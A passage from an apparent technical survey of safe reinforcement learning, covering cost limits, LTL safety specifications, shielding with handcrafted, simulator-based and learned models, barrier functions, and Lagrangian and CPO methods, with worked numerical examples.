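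*RECREG* avoids this problem by giving each step its own risk limit, with the limits adding up to no more than the risk allowed for the whole episode. If an episode has 250 steps and a total limit of 2.5%, equal limits would be 0.01% per step. Goodall and Belardinelli say that equal limits are usually too cautious, so they also test a version that carries unused risk forward.

### Cost limits and failure sets

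A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) expresses safety as a limit on cost. The environment charges a cost when the agent does something unsafe, for example 1 for each step in a red square. The agent must then solve this problem:

maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

The designer chooses the limit d. This constraint is easy to specify and suits harms that add up, such as wear or pollution. But it restricts only the average, so a policy can meet the limit despite a few terrible episodes if many others are good.

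Control engineers usually start with a failure set, which contains the states the system must never enter. For a drone, it might contain every position that overlaps a wall. Specifying a failure set is equivalent to specifying an invariant that is false in exactly those states. Engineers often define the set by a continuous quantity, such as the distance to the nearest wall minus the size of the drone. A negative value means failure, and a positive value measures how much room is left.

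Failure sets often come with a worst-case standard: no disturbance within an assumed range may push the system into the set. Könighofer and colleagues use a similar standard for shields with absolute guarantees, calling a state dangerous if the environment could force a violation from it whatever the agent does.

The same data can satisfy one of these specifications and violate another. In the grid world used by He and colleagues, one comparison agent had a cost limit of 5, and each episode lasted 500 steps. Suppose agent A completes 100 such episodes. In 99 it never enters a red square, but in the other it gets stuck in one for all 500 steps. Agent B spends exactly one step in a red square in every episode.

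| Specification | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 5 per episode | Met (5) | Met (1) |
| At least 99% of episodes without a violation | Met (99%) | Broken (0%) |
| Never enter the failure set | Broken | Broken |

Agent B is five times as safe as agent A when measured by cost, but agent A is far safer when measured by the share of clean episodes. The right measure depends on the harm. If each step in a red square wears down a tyre slightly, the total matters, so agent B is better. If the first step destroys the robot, agent A loses one robot in 100 episodes, while agent B loses 100.

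A low enough cost limit can also control the probability of a violation. If the cost counts violations, the probability of having at least one cannot be greater than the expected number. A limit of 0.01 therefore ensures that at least 99% of episodes have no violations, but a limit of 5 does not guarantee this. Goodall and Belardinelli set the limits for CMDP agents this way in their grid-world experiments, using 0.05, for example, where they wanted a 95% chance of safety.

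Discounting costs can weaken the limit, because late violations then count for very little. To avoid this, *RECREG* trains its backup policy on a cost that does not depend on when the violation happens.

### What people still have to decide

A specification can only refer to things that have a proposition. If the only propositions for a delivery robot are "collision" and "red light", no formula can forbid it from parking across a wheelchair ramp, and an agent that maximises reward will park there if it saves time. People have to identify such harms themselves before they can write formulas that forbid them.

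Checking safety also requires a reliable way to label states. He et al. assume that the environment reports at each step whether a violation has occurred. They describe this as a weaker assumption than earlier work on shields needed, because it doesn't require a model of how the environment behaves. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) similarly assume that an expert has labelled the states, which they consider more realistic than requiring a model. Labelling is easy in a simulator because the program has the position of every object, but a real robot has to work out from its sensors whether it has touched a person or a curtain. Könighofer et al. note that a shield can keep an agent out of states marked "collision" but cannot make a vision system classify objects correctly.

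Labelling errors are particularly harmful when violations are rare. Suppose a robot breaks a rule at one step in 10,000, and its detector raises a false alarm at one step in 1,000. About ten of every eleven recorded violations will then be false. A safety method that learns from these records will mostly learn to avoid harmless situations. If the detector also misses real violations, the method will learn that some dangerous situations are safe.

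Even experts can write a formula that differs from what they mean, as in the first *Seaquest* rule. In LTL, "always" includes the present step, so the printed formula also requires a diver on board at the moment the submarine leaves the surface. An empty submarine therefore violates it on the first dive. Adding X before the second G would give the rule that Goodall and Belardinelli describe in words.

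The same paper makes a similar mistake in a rule for a simulated robot that should avoid hazards and vases. The printed formula, G ¬(hazard ∧ vase), forbids only touching both at once. Replacing ∧ ("and") with ∨ ("or") would forbid touching either. Such mistakes are easy to overlook because the formula looks precise, and a program will check it as written even if it is the wrong rule.

### Which specifications can an agent learn to satisfy?

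Learning to follow a rule is harder than checking whether it has been followed. In 2021, Yang and colleagues studied agents that know nothing in advance about how their environment behaves and try to maximise the probability of satisfying an LTL formula. They used a common standard, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which requires an algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability in every possible environment. The number of samples it needs can depend only on the required accuracy and confidence and on the number of states and actions.

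Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula meets this standard if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a trace satisfies it. "Safe now and at the next step" is finitary, but "never reach state q" is not, so even the simplest invariant has no general guarantee.

The proof uses two environments. In each, the agent starts in state g and has two actions. One leads to a good state h with a small probability p, and the other leads to a bad state q with the same probability. Otherwise the agent stays in g. The environments differ only in which action leads to h.

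Until the agent has seen a move out of g, it can only guess. If δ is the acceptable chance of failure, it needs at least log(2δ) / log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 samples if p is one in a thousand, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on this problem, the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell.

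The problem comes from the unlimited horizon. With p at one in a million, the wrong action has only about a 0.01% chance of reaching q within 100 steps, so both guesses are almost equally good. But if the agent chooses the wrong action forever, it will reach q with certainty.

The result does not apply to bounded safety, because bounded safety concerns a fixed number of steps. It also does not apply to the grid-world rule, since every episode ends after 500 steps, or to the 30-step *Seaquest* rule if that rule applies only within an episode, which lasts at most 27,000 steps. Without that cap, the *Seaquest* rule would not be finitary, because the submarine could miss a deadline at any time in the future.

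Yang and colleagues describe several other ways to address this problem. One is to know something about the environment in advance, such as the smallest probability of any possible transition. In the example above, the agent could use this to work out how long it might have to wait. Another is to accept an algorithm that reports how good its policy is, even though it may report that it can guarantee nothing.

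A third way is to change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) identifies a broad class of objectives that allow PAC guarantees, roughly those whose value a program can estimate as accurately as needed from a long enough beginning of a run. Discounted reward is one of them. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, all the rewards after the first 1,000 steps together add less than 0.005 to the return. "Never reach q" lacks this property, because a single visit to q violates it, however late the visit comes.

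Theorists are also extending guarantees to objectives that require an agent to return to certain states repeatedly. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives the first nearly optimal bounds on the number of samples needed for a constrained version of this problem. It assumes a generative model, which is a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state. This assumption is realistic for a computer game but not for a real car, which nobody can place in every possible state.

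In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli take a more practical approach. They assume that if an action carries too much risk of an eventual violation, the risk of a violation within a fixed number of steps is also too high. This rules out environments like the one in the proof when p is very small. With a horizon of 30 steps and a risk threshold of 1%, for example, p would have to be at least about 0.0003.

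The assumption is reasonable for many physical dangers. A car that can no longer stop will soon hit the obstacle, and a submarine that stays down will run out of oxygen within a known time. The assumption is much less reasonable for slow damage, such as a bearing that wears a little with every hard stop and breaks months later.

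## What can a handcrafted model guarantee, and why does it not scale?

With an accurate handcrafted model of the environment, a shield can guarantee that the agent never breaks its specification, or that the chance of a violation stays below a fixed limit. The guarantee holds from the first training episode, whatever the agent has learned, but only if the environment behaves as the model predicts. A busy street is too complex for people to model accurately by hand, and an accurate model would be too large for a computer to search.

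### Classical shielding as a game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted an idea from conventional control programs to reinforcement learning. In one example, an agent opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and should learn to save energy. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

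The construction starts with two automata. The specification automaton tracks whether the agent has broken a rule, including how long ago the valve last moved. The other automaton, the handcrafted model, can be quite rough. For example, water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second. The heater determines the reward, but the model leaves it out because it doesn't affect safety.

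A program combines the two automata into a game between the agent and the environment. The agent chooses actions, and the environment can respond with anything the model permits, however unlikely. The agent wins if it never violates the specification.

The program then computes the winning region, which is the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with W₀, the set of all states without a violation, and repeatedly shrinks it:

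W_{i+1} = the states in W_i that have at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in W_i

When a pass removes nothing, the remaining states are the winning region. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are in this region.

The game for the water tank has 602 states. Its shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second could add 6 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres between the valve closing and when it can open again. The program derived both limits from the rules and the model, and neither appears in the specification.

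### A small grid

Könighofer and colleagues explain the computation with the example of a drone flying between buildings in a south-west wind. In a simplified version, the drone can move one cell north or one cell east, and the wind may turn either move into a diagonal move north-east. A building occupies three cells of column 5, and all cells from row D northwards are open.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
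|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| C | safe | safe | safe | safe | building |
| B | safe | safe | safe | dangerous | building |
| A | safe | safe | dangerous | dangerous | building |

The first pass removes 4A and 4B. From 4B, a move east hits the building, and a move north also hits it if the wind pushes the drone into 5C. The second pass removes 3A. No single move from 3A causes a crash, but a move north may end in 4B, and a move east always ends in 4A or 4B. The third pass removes nothing, so the computation stops.

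The shield therefore blocks the move east from 2A, 3B and 4C and allows every other move from the safe cells. In 2A, it intervenes while the drone is still two free cells away from the building. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game, so it is fast for any model that fits in memory.

### A shield before or after the learner

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. A preemptive shield comes before the learner and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield comes after the learner and replaces the chosen action if it is unsafe. The preemptive version requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as some versions of PPO and deep Q-learning do. The post-posed version works with any algorithm, and even with a policy already trained without a shield.

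When the shield replaces an action during training, the designer can penalize the rejected action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. In either case, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with such a shield never violates the specification, during training or afterwards. The proof holds for any learning algorithm, but it requires that the agent starts in the winning region, the shield receives correct labels, and the environment does only what the model permits. They also prove that the shield is minimally restrictive, meaning it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation no matter what the agent did next.

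They tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the water tank. A desktop computer built each shield for the grid worlds, car and tank in about two seconds or less. The car had to drive around a block without hitting a wall. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, the shield enforced rules about when the submarine must surface and when it may not, with no loss of score. In the larger grid world, only an agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best path. How a designer connects the shield to the learner can therefore affect performance even when safety is assured.

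### Shields that accept some risk

A shield with an absolute guarantee treats a rare gust of wind like a certain one. This can make a task impossible, since almost any flight could end in a crash if the weather is bad enough. Probabilistic shields use a model that also contains the probability of each outcome. For each state s, the program computes x_h(s), the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps:

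x_h(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) x_{h−1}(s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′, and x is 1 in every unsafe state. The shield allows an action if the resulting risk is no greater than a limit ε.

Suppose the wind in the grid above blows on 5% of moves. A drone that goes north from 3A crashes only if the wind blows twice in a row, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Going east from 3A carries a risk of about 9.5%. With a limit of 1%, the shield allows north and blocks east. It also lets the drone enter 3A, which the absolute shield does not. In 4B even the best move has a 5% risk, so the shield needs a fallback rule, such as taking the least risky action.

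Könighofer and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 5% wind and a look-ahead horizon of 20 steps. With a risk limit of zero, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building, which reduced its reward. With limits of 3% and 5%, it flew between the buildings but kept a little further from the walls than an unshielded drone. It also learned faster than with no shield or the zero-risk shield.

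These limits apply to each decision separately, so the risks can add up over an episode, as in the four-step example from the previous section. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves this problem by giving the agent a risk budget, called a safety level.

The program first computes β(s), an upper bound on the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. The usual algorithm approaches this probability from below, so stopping it early would understate the risk. They therefore use a variant called interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound. The agent starts with a budget q equal to the total risk allowed, p. With each action a, it also chooses a budget q′(s′) for every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

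Σ P(s, a, s′) q′(s′) ≤ q  and  q′(s′) ≥ β(s′)

The first condition stops the agent from creating extra budget, and the second ensures that it can always stay within the budget it has. If the agent picks its action at random, the first condition must hold on average.

In the four-step example, the budget starts at 0.1. The risky action leads to the bad state with probability 0.1, and the bad state needs a budget of 1. This uses the whole budget (0.1 × 1 = 0.1), so the budget for the good outcome must be 0. The agent can take the risk once and must then choose only safe actions.

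The shield guarantees that the probability of reaching an unsafe state in an episode is at most p, both during and after training. A limit of 1% still permits an average of ten violations per 1,000 training episodes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, as β becomes more exact, the best shielded policy comes arbitrarily close to the best policy that meets the limit, provided that some policy is strictly safer than required. Both results need a finite model with exact probabilities for everything relevant to safety, an assumption the researchers call strong, though most shielding methods share it.

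They tested the shield in six environments with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. The smallest had 81 states, and the largest, a version of *Pacman* with one ghost, had more than 100,000 even after they removed the coins from the model. The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training in every environment. Two standard methods that learn from a cost signal also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in all six. The shielded agent did learn more slowly on two maps with lava, where it had to find a detour that ordinary PPO ignored.

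### Using the simulator as the model

The program that runs a video game is a perfect model of it. Giacobbe and colleagues use the Atari emulator this way in bounded prescience shielding. Before each action, the shield simulates the agent's preferred choice for a fixed number of steps. If this leads to a violation, the shield rewinds the emulator and tries other sequences of actions. It then picks the action the agent ranks highest among those that begin at least one safe sequence. If there is no such action, it allows the agent's original choice. One safe sequence is enough because the games are deterministic, so the same actions will have the same results in the real game.

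This approach guarantees bounded safety with respect to the emulator. It requires no handcrafted model, but someone still has to write the rule that labels each state as safe or unsafe.

Giacobbe and colleagues tested seven trained, unshielded agents on each of 43 safety properties, and the agents passed 72 of the 301 tests. All seven violated the same 24 properties. Higher-scoring agents were generally safer, but no agent satisfied even half of the properties.

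Giacobbe and colleagues tested the shield on two of the agents without retraining them. With a horizon of five steps, it fixed every violation they had classed as shallow, meaning one that the agent could still have prevented within the last ten frames. However, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run for one agent, and 21 failed in every run for the other, both with and without the shield.

A longer horizon would help with some of these, but the number of action sequences to check grows exponentially. With n actions and H steps, there are up to n^H sequences. An Atari game has up to 18 actions, which gives about 1.9 million sequences for five steps and 3.6 trillion for ten. The shield usually checks far fewer, because the agent's own plan is often safe and the search stops there. The search takes longest in dangerous situations, when a quick decision may matter most.

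Some actions cause harm further in the future than any shield can feasibly look. In *Bowling*, one property requires the player to hit at least one pin. The throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames before the miss. A shield that looks five frames ahead therefore detects the problem only when the ball is almost at the pins and no action can change its path.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in small environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well that can drag it in. The table gives the probability that the final policy has an unsafe episode.

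| Horizon (steps) | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: unsafe | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

At the crossroads, a horizon of 75 steps was no better than one of 6, because the agent had to reject the dangerous road at the start. In the gravity environment, each extension of the horizon improved safety, but the agent gave up almost all its reward.

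### Reachability and barrier functions

Control engineers usually describe a machine by equations of motion instead of a list of states. In Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a program computes a value V(x) for each state x, which is the smallest safety margin that will ever occur if the controller acts as well as possible under the worst possible disturbances. The machine can stay safe from x if V(x) is positive. For example, if a robot drives towards a wall, can brake at 1 metre per second squared and faces no disturbances, V is its distance from the wall minus half the square of its speed. At 2 metres per second, it therefore needs more than 2 metres. Most machines have no such simple formula, so the program has to solve a differential equation on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per dimension, two dimensions require 10,000 values and six require a trillion, or about 4 terabytes of memory.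 In practice, grid-based methods handle about five dimensions, sometimes six. A standard drone model has twelve, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate.

A control barrier function, h(x), needs no grid. It is positive inside a safe region and zero on its edge. At every moment, a safety filter picks the control closest to the agent's choice that satisfies ḣ ≥ −αh, where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. The machine can approach the edge, but ever more slowly. For the robot at the wall, V can serve as h. If the robot is 1 metre away and moving at 1 metre a second, h is 0.5, and with α = 1 the filter makes it brake at 0.5 metres per second squared or harder. At h = 0 it must brake fully. The machine stays in the safe region forever if the equations are correct and some available control always satisfies the condition. The filter only evaluates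 h at the current state, so it can run on robots with dozens of dimensions. However, finding a valid h is difficult. Engineers often derive it by hand for a particular machine, and automatic searches usually become impractical at around ten dimensions.

### Where handcrafted models fail

A shield's safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. If a new pump fills the water tank at 3 litres a second instead of 2, the shield still allows the valve to open at 93 litres, which can bring the level to 102 and overflow the tank. The game also counts any event that the model rules out as a win for the agent, because no strategy can prepare for everything, so the tank's shield allows every action after such an event. Errors in probabilistic models can be harder to notice. In the drone example, if the wind blows on 10% of moves instead of 5%, the risk of going north from 3A quadruples to 1%.

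The number of states is another problem, because each new variable multiplies it. Suppose a model of the delivery robot has 100 × 100 positions, 8 directions and 5 speeds, which makes 400,000 states. Adding a pedestrian described the same way raises the total to 160 billion, and three pedestrians raise it to about 2.6 × 10²². Könighofer and colleagues report that the best shielding methods can handle billions of states, but say real applications may need far more.

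Designers can shrink a model by removing details that don't affect safety. This works very well in *Pacman*, where the coins alone have 2²⁸ (about 268 million) possible arrangements on a map with 28 free cells, none of which affects whether the ghost catches the player. It works less well on a street, because most of the complexity there comes from people and vehicles that a robot could hit.

Cameras create a different difficulty because a shield for the delivery robot needs the positions and speeds of pedestrians, but an image contains only pixel colours. In Alshiekh and colleagues' *Seaquest* experiment, the agent learned from the screen, while the shield received the submarine's depth, its oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the emulator. A real robot would need a vision system to estimate such variables, and the shield's proof does not cover errors in that system.

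Uncertainty about the current state also makes the shield harder to compute. If a pedestrian may be hidden behind a van, the computation has to cover every state that fits the observations so far. Finding the best policy under this uncertainty is very hard, and some versions of the problem are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Könighofer and colleagues note that a program can sometimes compute a cautious shield instead, which allows only some of the safe actions.

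A precomputed shield takes little computation at run time because it only looks up the current state in a table. When the environment changes, the table becomes outdated, and someone has to revise the model and recompute the table. Bounded prescience shielding avoids the table but has to search before every action. It also needs a simulator that it can set to the current situation and run faster than real time.

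### Why counting transitions is no remedy

An obvious alternative to writing a model is to learn one by counting. If an action in some state led to a collision in 3 of 1,000 attempts, its estimated collision probability is 0.3%. For a finite environment, the following number of visits m to each action in each state is enough:

m ≥ (|S|² / α²) log(2|A||S| / δ)

Here |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For each action in each state, α is the total error allowed across the probabilities of all next states, and δ is the accepted chance that some estimate misses this target. The square arises because the allowed error is divided among all next states, so each probability must be accurate to within α/|S|, and halving the error of an estimate takes about four times as many samples.

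For 10,000 states, 5 actions, α = 0.003 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 10⁸ / 0.000009, or about 1.1 × 10¹³, and the logarithm is about 14.5. Each action in each state therefore needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ visits. There are 50,000 combinations of state and action, so a robot that takes ten actions a second would need more than 25 billion years to make them all. Even a small environment, such as a single robot on a 100 × 100 grid, has 10,000 states.

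The bound gives a number of visits that is sufficient but not necessary. A sharper inequality that limits the total error directly reduces the number to about 1.5 billion, but the robot would still need more than 200,000 years to make that many visits.

Locality reduces the requirement much more. A robot on a grid can move only to nearby cells, so each action might have 5 possible next states instead of 10,000. If the designer knows which ones, the factor |S|² in the original bound becomes 5², and the required number of visits falls by a factor of 4 million, to about 40 million. The robot would still need about 6,400 years to visit everything that often, but a simulator running a million steps a second could do it in 23 days.

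Counting alone cannot prove that an unobserved transition is impossible, so the designer must know the possible next states in advance or assume a minimum probability for every transition that can occur. Counting also requires the same state to recur many times. States do recur on a grid, but two camera images of the same street are almost never identical.

### Building shields from generated or learned models

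Several methods from 2026 reduce the work of building a model or the need to know its probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that automatically translates the definition of a grid world, including slippery tiles and hostile characters, into a formal model and computes a shield from it. The model matches the environment by construction because both the model and the environment come from the same definition.

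In one test, the agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. Shields with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% kept violations low, while an unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In another, the agent had to avoid a pursuer. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded one never learned to escape reliably. Pranger and Könighofer state that their software currently lists every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces. The approach also requires an environment that is already formally defined, so it is more useful in simulators than in the real world.

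Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. While the agent learns, their program counts transitions and estimates an interval for each probability. Every 1,000 episodes, it computes a new shield from the intervals. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action because the risk could be as high as 30%, while an optimistic shield allows it because the risk could be as low as 10%.

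The robust version cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one the agent has hardly tried. If it blocks the rarely tried action, the agent never collects the data that could show that the action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent take a random action, unchecked by the shield, 5% of the time. This improves exploration but gives up any strict guarantee during training.

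Their five environments have between 202 and 2,000 states, and they repeated each experiment 100 times. In the gravity environment, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and about 4% with the learned one. The learned shield also reduced the reward from 30.4 to 8.3, whereas a shield with the true probabilities allowed a reward of 19.9 with similar safety. In an aircraft environment with 1,665 states, the learned shield did not help, and about 8% of episodes were unsafe despite its 5% risk threshold. The other aircraft moved at random, so its behaviour took more data to learn, and the shield mostly had to fall back on the least risky action available.

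A stricter approach collects the data before training starts. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) sample every action in every state of a simulator and compute intervals that, with 95% confidence, all contain the true transition probabilities. They then apply the risk-budget method from 2025, but assume the worst probabilities within the intervals. If the intervals are correct, every policy that the shield permits stays within the risk limit during and after training.

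The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state, far fewer than the 40 million calculated above. The method tolerates less accurate estimates because it accounts for the remaining uncertainty. At 20,000 samples, an interval extends roughly two percentage points either side of the estimate, which makes the shield more cautious. With too few samples, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the risk limit. As the number of samples grew, the reward approached that of a shield using the true model. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned more reward but frequently exceeded the risk limit when data was scarce. Each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes, so the proof is better evidence of the robust shield's safety than the measurements are.

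The models behind these shields had between 225 and 4,950 states. One environment had 44,440 possible observations, which the designers reduced to 2,222 states by removing a variable that did not affect safety. The method still relies on people to decide which variables affect safety. It also needs a simulator, where the program can collect samples without violations causing harm.

Gaussian processes can extend learned models to continuous states. These statistical models predict a value, such as a drone's next height, and a standard deviation that grows as the input gets further from the data. A shield can treat every next state within, for example, three standard deviations as possible and protect the agent against the worst of them. Könighofer and colleagues cite a 2019 framework by Fisac and others as an example of this Bayesian approach for robots. The guarantee depends on the prior,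 which is an assumption made before seeing the data about how smoothly the machine's behaviour varies. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add that one such method requires a known Lyapunov function, a mathematical certificate of stability that is hard to construct.

Gaussian processes need relatively little data, which suits expensive robots, but exact calculations soon become slow. A robot that records ten transitions a second collects 10,000 in about 17 minutes. The calculation then involves a matrix of 100 million numbers, and doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. Approximations are faster, but standard Gaussian processes also work best with a handful of input variables because they rely on the distance between inputs. With raw images, that distance can be misleading because a cloud passing over an empty street may change more pixels than a child stepping into the street.

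## Can an agent learn safety from a cost signal alone?

An agent can learn to keep its average cost below a limit when its only safety information is a number it receives after each action. This needs no handcrafted model, and some methods work from camera images. But a limit on average cost permits some violations, and an agent with no other knowledge has to do harm before it can learn what to avoid. The strongest recent methods therefore start with extra information, such as recorded data or a cautious policy.

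### A price that the algorithm adjusts

In symbols, a CMDP asks for the policy π with the highest expected reward J_r(π) whose expected cost J_c(π) is at most d. The Lagrangian method, a popular way to solve this problem, replaces the limit with a price λ on each unit of cost:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

We can see why this works by imagining an opponent who looks at the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which makes L equal to the reward. The policy with the highest L against this opponent is therefore the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the limit.

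In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy a little by ordinary reinforcement learning, with λ times the cost subtracted from the reward. Then it measures the average cost of recent episodes and updates the price, with a step size α:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_c − d))

The designer chooses a cost limit, and the algorithm searches for the penalty weight that enforces it. With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 60 and a step size of 0.01, the weight rises by 0.01 × (60 − 25) = 0.35. If the weight was 1 before, each unit of cost now takes 1.35 off the agent's reward. If the measured cost were 15, the weight would fall by 0.1.

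### Why price and cost oscillate

Suppose the next measured costs are 50, 40, 30 and 25. The penalty weight rises by a further 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, bringing its total rise to 0.80, and stops rising only when the cost reaches the limit of 25. The weight is then at its highest, so the agent keeps getting more cautious even though it already meets the limit. If the cost drops to 10, the weight falls by 0.15 per update and takes more than five updates to return to its old level. By then it may be too low, and the cost climbs above the limit again.

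When the cost limit is tight, an agent recovers more slowly from a penalty weight that has risen too high. Cost cannot fall below zero, so the weight can drop by at most 0.25 per update with a limit of 25, and by at most 0.02 with a limit of 2. At the tighter limit, undoing a rise of 0.80 takes at least 40 updates, during which the agent may barely attempt its task.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The price adds up all past errors, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller oscillates. When a simulated four-legged robot learned to press buttons under a cost limit of 200, its cost and price swung up and down throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the price:

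λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I Σe + K_D Δ)

Here e is the current excess over the limit, Σe is the sum of past excesses, and Δ is the rise in cost since the last update. The K_P term responds immediately to changes in the excess. With K_P = 0.02, this term shrinks from 0.70 to 0.30 as the cost falls from 60 to 40, which offsets the growing sum. The K_D term raises the penalty weight while the cost is rising, before the cost reaches the limit. On the same robot task, using all three terms damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

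If the limit is tight and the first policy is very unsafe, the sum grows quickly at the start, which can still cause problems. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum with a weighted average. After ten updates with an excess of 35, the sum is 350, whereas the average cannot exceed 35. However, when the excess returns to zero, the average and the penalty weight do too. If the agent needs a positive penalty weight to behave safely, its cost will therefore settle slightly above the limit.

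The delivery robot is an extreme case because it has only two routes and switches between them when the penalty per collision crosses about 1,667. The risky route exceeds the operator's limit by 0.011 collisions an hour, while the safe route is 0.001 below it, so the penalty rises eleven times as fast as it falls. If the robot adapts immediately, it spends one hour in twelve on the risky route, and its average over all of training meets the limit exactly. But an engineer who stops training at a random moment has a one-in-twelve chance of keeping a policy that collides at twelve times the limit.

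### Limiting the size of each update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to keep the policy close to satisfying the cost limit throughout training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) presented it as the first general method with such a guarantee for neural-network policies.

The difficulty is that the agent has data only from its current policy π_k, and these data cannot give the exact cost of a different policy, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on CPO, points out. CPO therefore assumes that a slightly changed policy will visit roughly the same states. In those states it uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which measures how much more future cost action a brings than the current policy's usual behaviour. CPO then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward advantage that satisfies two conditions:

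J_c(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d  and  KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ

The first constraint keeps the predicted cost within the limit. The second restricts how much the action probabilities can change, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so that the prediction stays roughly accurate.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected discounted cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

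where ε is the largest cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has on average in any state. The last term is the price of assuming unchanged states, and it can be very large. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it comes to 140. If the environment charges at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so in this case the guarantee excludes nothing. With γ = 0.9 the same term is about 1.3, which is useful, but the agent then plans only about ten steps ahead.

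Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably keeps every policy within the limit if the first policy meets it. They did not use it because its steps would be too small in practice.

### Safety critics and recovery policies

A safety critic estimates the danger of a particular action, which a limit on the policy's average cost does not do. One simple version learns a value Q(s, a) from the agent's own experience. The target is 1 if the action immediately causes a violation, and otherwise γ times the critic's value for the next state and action. Repeated updates raise the values of the states and actions that led to the violation, starting with the most recent.

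The discount factor sets how early the warning comes. With γ = 0.9, a crash that is certain to happen in 5 steps has a value of 0.59, and one that is certain to happen in 20 steps has a value of 0.12. If the agent treats values above 0.3 as dangerous, it gets at most 11 steps of warning.

Engineers can train a second policy, the recovery policy, to choose the actions with the lowest critic values. When the task policy proposes an action whose critic value is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The critic and recovery policy serve as a shield and a backup policy, but the agent learns both from the cost signal. *SafeExplorer*, by contrast, required the designer to supply a working recovery controller.

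The critic and the recovery policy depend on the same data. If that data includes few falls from stairs, the critic cannot estimate the danger of stairs correctly, and the recovery policy has little training there. The task policy makes this worse, because if it is trained to find high-reward actions that the critic rates as safe, it will tend to find those whose danger the critic underestimates.

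*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* adapts a safety critic to images. The critic takes a learned model's latent state as input instead of the pixels, and the model predicts safety violations as well as rewards.

### Lagrangian methods against CPO in 2019

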